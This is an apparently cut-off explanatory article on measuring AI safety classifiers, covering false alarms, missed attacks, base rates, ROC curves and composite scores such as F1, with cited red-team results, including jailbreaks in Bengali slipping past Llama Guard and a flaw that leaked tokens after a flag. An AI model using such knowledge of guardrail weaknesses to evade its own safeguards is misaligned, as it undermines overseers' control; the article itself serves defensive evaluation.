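# Missed attacks and false alarms in AI safety classifiers: false positive rates, combined scores and thresholds

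## The two errors of a safety classifier and how they are measured

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, for harm or signs of an attack. When the score reaches a set level, the classifier triggers an action, usually a block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable language models, as smaller automated systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output.

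A safety classifier can let an attack through, which is called a miss or false negative, or flag a legitimate request, which is called a false alarm or false positive. Making it flag more readily reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a figure for one error means little without a figure for the other.

An attack here means any input that the classifier should stop, such as a plain harmful request, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around a model's safety mechanisms so that it produces harmful content. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, defines a prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* as input that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. An example is an instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads.

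A benign request is one that the policy in force allows, though the limits of the policy are not always where a user would expect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, including a safety margin of content that it considered very likely benign. Under that rule, a flag on a harmless question inside the margin was correct, but Anthropic counts such flags as false positives. A published false positive rate therefore depends on how the testers labelled their requests.

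### Where the classifier sits and what a flag does

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts them by when they act. Some score the prompt before it reaches the main model. If they flag it, the model doesn't have to generate an answer, but the classifier has only the prompt to judge. Others act while the model is running, often using its internal signals, which requires access to the model's inner workings. The rest score the finished answer, so the user has to wait until it is complete.

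Working systems combine these positions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) paired a classifier on the request with a second one that rescores the answer at every token (a word or part of a word). The system stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the request, because attackers had found ways to elicit answers that look harmless on their own.

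Context can also reduce false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran WildGuard, an open moderation model, on a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look toxic. It flagged more than 10% of them when given only the prompts, and fewer than 5% when also given the answers.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. In the simplest design, a stock refusal replaces the answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged request to Fable 5 usually goes to one of the company's less capable Opus models, which has its own safeguards, and the user sees a notice of the switch. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag.

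A flag can also simply trigger a second check. Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade in which a first classifier that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Refusing a tenth of all conversations would make a product unusable, but sending them to a second classifier only takes some extra computing. The first stage can therefore use a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

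### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Every request is either an attack or benign, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. Suppose testers run a classifier on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign requests, and it flags 900 of the attacks and 100 of the benign requests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives, or misses) | 1,000 |
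| Benign requests | 100 (false positives, or false alarms) | 900 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the row of attacks, the detection rate is the share that the classifier flags, 900 / 1,000 = 90%, and the miss rate is the share that it misses, 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The detection rate is also called the true positive rate, recall or defense rate. In the row of benign requests, the false positive rate is the share that the classifier flags, 100 / 1,000 = 10%.

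Precision is calculated from the column of flagged requests. Of the 1,000 flagged requests, 900 were attacks, so precision is 90%. It matches the detection rate by coincidence in this example, where half of the requests are attacks. If attacks were rarer, the same classifier would have lower precision. The other rates don't change with the proportion of attacks, as long as the kinds of attacks and benign requests stay the same.

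The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. In this example, it is 1,000 / 2,000 = 50%. It is the easiest figure to collect on live traffic because it doesn't require knowing which requests are attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on production traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of that traffic. The flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier missed.

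Any one of these rates is easy to perfect on its own. A classifier that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100%, and one that blocks nothing has a false positive rate of zero. If a test contains 1,000 attacks, a classifier that flags only the most blatant one has a precision of 100% but misses the other 999. The detection rate and the false positive rate are therefore usually quoted as a pair, called the operating point. The classifier in the table operates at 90% detection and 10% false positives.

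### Moving the threshold, and improving the classifier

Most classifiers produce a score, and their error rates depend on the threshold at which the system flags an input. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

An idealised model shows the size of the exchange. Let the scores of benign requests follow a bell curve, let the scores of attacks follow a second bell curve of the same width, and let d be the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If t is the threshold, measured from the benign peak, then

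false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The worked example fits d = 2.56 and t = 1.28. The table below holds that classifier fixed, moves only its threshold, and sets beside it a better classifier with d = 3.5. All the numbers are illustrative.

| False alarms per 1,000 benign requests | Attacks flagged per 1,000, classifier from the example | Attacks flagged per 1,000, better classifier |
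|---|---|---|
| 200 | 957 | 996 |
| 100 | 900 | 987 |
| 50 | 821 | 968 |
| 10 | 594 | 880 |
| 1 | 299 | 659 |

A stricter blocking policy moves the system up a column, so it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. A more lenient policy has the opposite effect. Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one means switching to a better classifier, which flags more attacks at the same number of false alarms because its scores separate attacks from harmless inputs more cleanly. Its owner can instead use the improvement to reduce false alarms. At 10 false alarms per 1,000, it flags nearly as many attacks as the weaker classifier does at 100.

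Developers often choose a false-alarm rate first, then set the threshold to match it. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the system withstood attack.

It can be hard to tell a better classifier from a looser one from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on a rewritten set of rules, and biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests. A higher threshold on the old classifier could have produced the same drop. Whether the classifier really improved depends on how much harmful content it misses compared with the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no detection rates from before and after the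 change. The new rules also exempted benign uses in more detail, so part of the change is in what the classifier was trained to flag, not only in how well it learned to flag it.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from Second World War radar engineering, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, to the top right corner, where it flags everything. Flagging requests at random gives a straight diagonal between these corners, because a random process that flags 30% of attacks also flags 30% of benign requests. A perfect classifier reaches the top left corner, where it flags every attack and no benign requests.

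The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign request, and the reason is quite simple. Take one benign request and set the threshold at its score. The detection rate at that threshold is the share of attacks that score at least as high. Now do this for each of the 1,000 benign requests in turn. Each one moves the curve along by a thousandth of its width, and the detection rate is the curve's height at that step, so the average of the heights is the area. (Ties count as half.)

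Flagging at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The two classifiers in the table have similar AUROCs, about 0.965 and 0.993, but at one false alarm per 1,000 the better one flags more than twice as many attacks. This is possible because the AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no deployer would use.

### Classifier errors, model refusals and successful attacks

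Over-refusal is the denial of a legitimate request, either by the classifier or by the language model itself, which also learns in training to refuse some requests. The false positive rate counts only the classifier's share of these denials. If the classifier flags 1% of benign requests and the model refuses another 4%, the over-refusal rate is 5%, and adjusting the classifier's threshold can reduce that rate by at most one percentage point.

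Developers who build on Claude can tell a classifier's refusal from the model's own. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal arrives as a response with a special stop reason, a failed input check returns an error code, and the model's own refusal appears as ordinary text. Because a classifier's refusal is technically a successful response, monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

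Developers stack safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A jailbreak succeeds only if the classifier lets it pass and the model produces the harmful content. The attack success rate counts only the attempts that get through both, so it can be low even when the classifier blocks few attacks.

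Wang and colleagues measured both how many attacks get past a guardrail and how many succeed. They ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5, counting an attack as successful only at 5. On average, 23.7% of the attacks succeeded with no guardrail, and 22.7% succeeded when Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, screened the prompts. Llama Guard let 70.4% of the attacks through, and the model itself stopped most of those, so the 22.7% success rate should not be read as the share of attacks that Llama Guard missed.

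The attacks written in Bengali make the point more sharply. Llama Guard missed 95.2% of them and the attack success rate was 4.4%, exactly what it was without the classifier. (A failed attack need not mean a refusal. An answer too vague or muddled to earn a 5 also counts as a failure.)

Multiplying the classifier's failure rate by the model's does not give the failure rate of the whole system. If the two failed independently within each kind of attack, the average attack success rate would be about 19.5%. The measured rate is higher, at 22.7%, which suggests that attacks that beat the model also tend to beat Llama Guard. The gap is modest, though, and the runs are not strictly comparable because three of the nine attack methods adapt their prompts to the defence they face.

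The classifier's placement also complicates the comparison. When Llama Guard screened answers instead of prompts, the share of attacks it let pass fell from 70.4% to 22.5%, but the attack success rate, also 22.5%, hardly changed. This is probably because a refusal contains nothing harmful for the classifier to miss, so its pass rate on answers also reflects the model's own refusals.

Sharma and colleagues include the baseline needed to interpret such figures. Their system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. If the model's own refusals stayed the same, the classifiers stopped at least 81 of every 86 attempts that the model would have let through, or about 94%. They report the drawback in the same way, as an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on live traffic over the model alone.

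A correct flag does not stop harmful output until the system acts on it. In red teaming of an earlier prototype, outsiders tried to break the defence for a bounty, and one report at first looked like a jailbreak that worked on all the test questions. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

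## Why rare attacks demand a very low false positive rate

When half of all requests are attacks, 90% of the requests flagged by a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate are attacks. Attacks are much rarer in live traffic. When they are rare enough, most of the classifier's flags are false alarms, even though its error rates haven't changed.

Suppose 1,000 of one million requests are attacks, and a classifier detects 95% of attacks and flags 1% of benign requests. It flags 950 attacks and 9,990 benign requests, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct (its precision). Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to 999 and raises precision to 48.7%, so slightly more than half of the flags are still wrong.

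Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate (the share of all requests that are attacks), D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here πD is the share of all traffic that consists of flagged attacks, and (1 − π)F is the share that consists of flagged benign requests. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a flag is right:

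true flags / false flags = π / (1 − π) × D / F

The classifier's quality affects precision only through the ratio D / F. In the example that ratio is 95, so a flag raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999. Better detection barely helps, because D can't go above 100%, and perfect detection would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Almost all the room for improvement is in lowering F, which can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

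The table shows precision at 95% detection.

| Share of requests that are attacks | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. As a rule of thumb, about half of the flags are correct when the false positive rate equals the base rate of attacks.

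Most tests use an attack rate close to the one in the top row. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents hijacked through planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector trained for the paper had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates and attacks in half of the sessions, the formula gives a precision of about 80%.

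### From intrusion detection to AI traffic

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this argument to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of an installation with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

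Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 benign records. About 66% of its alarms are then real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 benign records, only around 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits such a detector's value. Several published detectors he examined had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times his target.

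He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. He believed a security officer would soon learn to ignore a system with many false alarms, but nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills.

Later measurements from a real security operations centre look even worse than his scenario. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who observed between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. The precision depends on what counts as an attack, however. Another 27% of the alerts were attack attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and counting these as attacks raises the precision to about 27%. A further 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business reason. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) states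 that the field still has no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is.

The same arithmetic applies fully to AI traffic, and *PromptShield* (2025), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, starts from it. Axelsson's concern that a tired security officer will stop trusting the alarm applies less well. A safety classifier usually blocks requests by itself, so there may be no such officer, and false alarms harm the people whose requests it blocks. Axelsson's base rate doesn't apply, because each AI service has its own, which is usually unknown.

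### How common attacks are

AI companies seldom publish what share of their traffic is attacks. Abbasi and colleagues had to assume a range of 1% to 10%, and the size of their test pools set the lower end. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in their OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that only AI developers have access to representative production data.

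The closest published figures concern other rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures show how rare a safety-relevant message can be in general traffic, although they are not attack rates. At a base rate of 0.01%, a classifier with 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in more than 99% of its flags. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

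A published flag rate also puts a rough ceiling on the base rate of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system, which looks for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flags 0.05% of queries. If every flag were right and the system caught 95% of attacks, about 1 in 1,900 queries would be an attack. If it caught only half of the attacks, the ceiling would be 1 in 1,000. Any false flags would lower both ceilings, and the real base rate could be far below them. If it were 1 in 100,000, at most 1 in 50 flags would be right, even at this very low flag rate.

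Measuring the base rate directly has the same problem, because the measurement needs its own classifier. That classifier's flag rate is πD + (1 − π)F, and when attacks are rare, the second term, which comes from false positives, can be much larger than the first. Williams and colleagues, who were studying a different question, had a language model judge whether conversations were tests or real use. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the tests but also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Treating that flag rate as a base rate would imply that about one in 19 ChatGPT conversations was a formal evaluation.

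How rare an event is also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The message rate applies to a classifier that scores messages, and the user rate applies to one that scores accounts. Sometimes a single message is the wrong unit because, as OpenAI notes in a later post, signs of risk can be spread across a conversation. Axelsson had the same difficulty with log records and settled it by declaring ten records to be one event.

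Attackers can also raise the base rate by making many attempts. The outsiders who attacked Cunningham and colleagues' final system made roughly 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or more than 100 an hour. A few people working at that pace would account for very little of ChatGPT's traffic but could account for much of a small service's.

### What one user meets over a session

A false positive rate of 1% sounds tolerable for a single request. But people send many requests, and one false block can spoil a whole piece of work. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n benign requests is

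1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

For 20 requests at 1%, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. At 0.1% it is 2%.

Agents make this worse because a single task can involve many checks that the user never sees. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt injection detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs, produced by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. A task counted as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of the outputs and blocked 12.4% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% and blocked 59.8%.

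The number of tasks blocked also depends on how the false alarms are spread across tasks. ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of outputs, or 12 outputs, and blocked 12.4% of tasks, or 12 tasks, so each false alarm blocked a different task. PIGuard flagged about 100 outputs in 58 tasks. Many of its false alarms fell in tasks it had already blocked, so they did not add to the number of blocked tasks.

For human users, errors are not independent because people keep asking about the same things. A biologist who works with viruses asks about them all day, and her questions share words and topics with the requests that a biology classifier is supposed to stop. As an illustration, suppose a classifier has an average false positive rate of 0.1%, and biologists send 1% of the benign requests but receive half of the false alarms. Their false positive rate is then 5%, and 64% of their 20-request sessions contain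 at least one false block, compared with 1% of everyone else's. Across all sessions the figure is 1.6%, slightly less than the 2% that independence would predict, even though the biologists can barely use the product.

Published evidence suggests that gaps of this size are realistic. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, it flagged 66.9%. A team that tested this detector only on web pages would not learn how often it raises false alarms inside an agent.

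Two classifiers calibrated to the same average refusal rate can still affect some users differently. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a probe (a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations) to the same 0.1% refusal rate as their separate classifiers, but the probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often. A scientist would therefore have reason to prefer the separate classifiers, even though the average rates are the same.

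Precision also depends on the mix of benign traffic. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Their detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### Putting a price on both errors

Low precision does not by itself show that a classifier is too strict. The classifier in the opening example blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests per million whether attacks are common or rare. Rarity changes how many attacks it stops in exchange. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it makes 10.5 false blocks for each attack it stops, and at 1 in 10,000 it makes 105. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs:

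expected cost per request = base rate × cost of a miss × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × cost of a false block × false positive rate

In the first half of the formula, the base rate times the miss rate is the chance that a request is an attack and the classifier misses it. In the example, that is 0.1% × 5%, or 50 requests per million. The cost of a miss is the average harm from these missed attacks, including the many that do no harm because the model refuses or gives a useless answer.

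If 99.9% of requests are benign and the classifier blocks 1% of those, it wrongly blocks 9,990 requests per million. Each false block denies a user an answer. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, reduced trust in the safeguard and extra operating costs as harms. Moving a flagged user to a weaker model should do less harm than refusing outright.

Without a classifier, every attack reaches the model and there are no false blocks. So the classifier in the example pays for itself only if stopping one attack is worth more than 10.5 false blocks. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the break-even point is about one. (A deployer can also compare thresholds this way.)

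The case for a very low false positive rate is weaker when a miss could do great harm. If a miss could help someone build a biological weapon, it might do as much harm as many thousands of false blocks, and a deployer could reasonably accept a precision of 1%. Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The same precision is hard to defend if the worst outcome of a miss is an offensive joke. Nobody can estimate the harm of a miss in the biological weapon case with much confidence, and I expect most disagreements about how strict a classifier should be to come from different estimates of that harm.

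The formula also ignores who is affected by each error. It counts ten false blocks on ten people the same as ten on one biologist, although the biologist may well stop using the product after the third.

### When a flag only triggers a second check

Precision may matter much less if a flag only leads to a closer look, but too many false alarms can still overwhelm reviewers. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on spotting malicious system commands, argues that it is better to have human analysts sift through more false positives than to risk missing real attacks. It also reports far more false alarms than the researchers expected and warns that they would likely flood analysts.

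The objection fails at scale if people review the flags. If the million requests in the example arrive in one day, the classifier produces 10,940 flags. Reviewing them at one minute each takes 182 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for about 23 people. The reviewers would also miss more attacks, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory task similar to X-ray baggage screening, the error rate was 7% when half of the images contained a target and 30% when fewer than 1% did.

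*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which delay action until there is more evidence. This costs less than acting on every signal, and it avoids ignoring signals, which would make the detector useless. Waiting suits attacks in which an intruder stays in a network for days, but it is less useful against a jailbreak that gives the attacker what they want in a single answer.

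The objection is strongest when the second check is automatic. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently. If it receives 950 attacks and 9,990 benign requests, it flags about 903 of the attacks and 100 of the benign requests, which raises precision from 8.7% to 90%. The final cascade of Cunningham and colleagues worked in broadly the same way on live traffic. Its first stage sent about 5.5% of queries to the second, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those were ultimately flagged, so the first stage's very low precision hardly mattered.

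It is optimistic, though, to assume that the two checks make independent errors. If one classifier wrongly flags a harmless question about viruses, another is likely to flag it too. If the second check flags 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, 1,998 benign requests stay blocked and precision is only 31%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the probe a better choice to combine with a classifier. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result doesn't show whether a probe and a classifier also disagree about harmless biology questions.

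A second check also loses attacks. In the independent case, detection falls from 95% to about 90%, because each attack now has two chances to be missed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured both this loss and the false alarms in a security pipeline where Google's Gemini model sorts the alerts as the last step. The complete pipeline kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day across three test environments, and 57% on three new ones. Even that result depended on a fixed policy that set which alerts the model could close. The miss rate in the cost formula should include attacks that a second check wrongly clears as well as those the first classifier never flagged.

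## What averages, F1 and other single scores conceal

The cost formula requires a base rate and a weight for each type of error, and a deployer may know neither. Many tests instead combine the detection rate and the false positive rate into a composite score. That score still weights each type of error, but the weights are usually unstated.

The crudest combined score is the plain average of the detection rate and the false positive rate. It fails because a higher false positive rate raises the score, even though it makes the classifier worse. A perfect classifier detects 100% of attacks with no false positives, so it scores 50. A classifier that blocks everything has 100% on both rates and scores 100, while flagging requests by coin toss also scores 50. Few people would compute this average on purpose, but it can easily happen in a spreadsheet that averages the share of flagged prompts over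 several datasets, one of which is benign.

The fix is to turn the false positive rate around before averaging:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

A perfect classifier has a balanced accuracy of 100%, while blocking everything, blocking nothing and tossing a coin all score 50%. Medical researchers use a related score called Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Youden proposed it in 1950 as one minus the sum of the two error rates, according to *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so the two scores always rank classifiers in the same order. On a ROC plot, J is the height of the operating point above the diagonal.

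### Three classifiers that all score 90

The table compares three classifiers on a million requests, including 1,000 attacks. All three have a balanced accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.80.

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 90% | 80.1% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 100 | 199 |
| Benign requests blocked | 189,810 | 99,900 | 999 |

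The score of 90 doesn't help in choosing between the two classifiers, because it doesn't show that the strict one blocks 190 times as many benign requests as the lenient one and misses about a twentieth as many attacks. The strict classifier refuses almost one in five harmless questions, which is too many for an ordinary chatbot, but a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA might accept that rate.

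The tie also hides a difference in quality. In the bell-curve model from the first section, the middle classifier's two peaks lie 2.56 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.2 for the strict classifier and 3.9 for the lenient one. If the owner of the lenient classifier lowered its threshold until it flagged 10% of benign requests, it would detect 99.6% of attacks, compared with 90% for the middle classifier at the same rate. The lenient classifier is the best of the three and ties only because of where its owner set the threshold. A composite score taken at one threshold depends on both how well the classifier separates attacks from benign requests and how strict the threshold is.

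### The price hidden in equal weights

In balanced accuracy, a one-percentage-point rise in the detection rate offsets a one-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate. In the example, one point of detection is 10 attacks and one point of the false positive rate is 9,990 benign requests, so one missed attack counts as much as 999 false blocks.

The expected-cost formula gives the price for any base rate π. Cutting the miss rate by one point saves an amount proportional to π × the cost of a miss. Raising the false positive rate by one point adds an amount proportional to (1 − π) × the cost of a false block. The two cancel when

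cost of a miss / cost of a false block = (1 − π) / π

Balanced accuracy counts one missed attack as equal to one false block when half of all requests are attacks, 99 false blocks when 1 in 100 are, and 9,999 when 1 in 10,000 are. A team that picks a classifier by balanced accuracy therefore accepts a trade-off that depends on how often other people attack its service.

Smits (2010) derived this result for medical tests in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. If 25% of a population has a disease, J weights one missed patient as heavily as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed. If 75% has it, J weights one healthy person wrongly diagnosed as heavily as three missed patients. Smits gave the example of a fictitious test with three possible thresholds and the same error rates in both populations. For a doctor who considers both errors equally bad, the highest threshold was best in the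 first population and the middle one was best in the second, but J was largest at the middle threshold in both.

Youden said his index treats both errors as equally undesirable and does not depend on the sizes of the two groups. Smits showed that both claims can hold only when the groups are the same size. He found it hard to imagine an oncologist who would mind missing a lung cancer more in a woman than in a man because fewer women have the disease.

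Counting one missed attack as 999 false blocks is not absurd in itself, and for biological weapons that weight may be far too low. The next table gives each example classifier's weighted error total, measured in false blocks, for three different weights on a missed attack.

| | Miss = 100 false blocks | Miss = 999 false blocks | Miss = 10,000 false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 100,000 | 999,000 | 10,000,000 |
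| Strict | 190,810 | 199,800 | 289,810 |
| Middle | 109,900 | 199,800 | 1,099,900 |
| Lenient | 20,899 | 199,800 | 1,990,999 |

If a missed attack counts as much as 999 false alarms, the three classifiers do the same total harm, which is what their equal balanced accuracy means. The lenient classifier does the least harm of the three if a missed attack counts for less than that, and the strict one does if it counts for more. The middle classifier, which catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless inputs, is never the single best choice. If a missed attack counts as much as 100 false alarms, the middle and strict classifiers both do more harm than having no classifier, although their balanced accuracy is 90% and that of no classifier is 50%.

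Plain accuracy, the share of all requests that the classifier handles correctly, counts a missed attack and a false block equally. On this traffic, a system that blocks nothing has an accuracy of 99.9%. The lenient classifier makes 1,198 errors, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.88%.

Smits thought J suited screening for a rare disease, where a heavy weight on misses is reasonable because a positive result only sends someone to see a doctor. The closest equivalent here is a classifier whose flags only trigger an automatic check that uses little compute. Smits objected to using J by default, without asking whether its weighting of misses against false alarms is right for the task.

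### F1 and the mix of the test set

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, or recall. The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab / (a + b), and it lies closer to the lower of the two than the plain average does. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, the middle classifier has 90% precision and a 90% detection rate, so its F1 is 0.90. In the million requests above, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 900 attacks and 99,900 benign requests, so its precision falls to 0.9% and its F1 to about 0.018.

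The ranking changes as well.

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, half of the test set attacks | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| F1, 1 attack in 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.572 |

On the balanced test set, the strict classifier has the highest F1 and the lenient one the lowest. At the real base rate the order reverses, by a wide margin. A developer who chose by F1 on the balanced set would pick the strict classifier, which blocks 189,810 people's requests.

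F1 also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. The weighting changes with the score, although a view of how harmful an attack is shouldn't depend on how good the classifier is. One more miss lowers F1 by about as much as 2 / F1 − 1 more false alarms, which is 1.2 false alarms for a classifier with an F1 of 0.90. On a balanced test set, each benign prompt represents 999 times as many live requests as each attack does, so the ratio in live traffic is about 1,200 false blocks per miss. When F1 is calculated at the real base rate, the ratio is 2.5 false alarms per miss for the lenient classifier and 112 for the middle one.

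A detector can have a respectable F1 and still raise many false alarms. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports an F1 of 0.78 for a deepset detector in a test of open guardrails against instructions planted in emails. Its recall was 1.0 and its precision 0.64, so it caught every attack, but 36% of its flags were wrong. If half the test set were attacks, its false positive rate would be 56%. If 64% were attacks, a detector that flagged every input would have the same F1, recall and precision.

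Microsoft's guide to measuring the scorers in PyRIT, its red-teaming tool, recommends F1 for "balanced scenarios". It advises prioritising precision when false positives are a serious problem and recall when misses are. This advice is sound, but a team that follows it still has to recalculate precision for its own base rate.

### Scores that punish a lopsided classifier

The harmonic mean of the detection rate and one minus the false positive rate doesn't depend on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs in the test set, because each rate is measured on only one kind of input. A classifier that blocks everything or nothing scores zero, because one of the two terms is zero, whereas balanced accuracy would give it 50%.

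The harmonic mean of two numbers is lower than their plain average by δ² / m, where m is the plain average and δ is half the difference between the numbers. The middle classifier's two numbers are equal, so its harmonic mean is also 0.900. The strict classifier, with 0.99 and 0.81, scores 0.891, and the lenient one, with 0.801 and 0.999, scores 0.889.

Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a classifier that blocks too much is penalized as much as one that misses too much, and the strict and lenient classifiers score almost the same. The score also ranks the middle classifier first, although it never has the lowest cost in the cost table. The harmonic mean rewards balance between the two rates, but balance does not in itself lower the cost.

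The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, whether a request is an attack and whether the classifier flags it. It runs from −1 to 1, and unlike F1 it takes the true negatives into account. If q is the flag rate, it can be written as

Matthews coefficient = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

On a balanced test set, the coefficient is 0.81 for the strict classifier, 0.80 for the middle one and 0.82 for the lenient one. At 1 attack in 1,000, the values fall to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.60. So the coefficient reflects the large number of false alarms if someone calculates it at the real base rate, but a balanced test set hides them, much as it does with F1.

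### Composite scores in use

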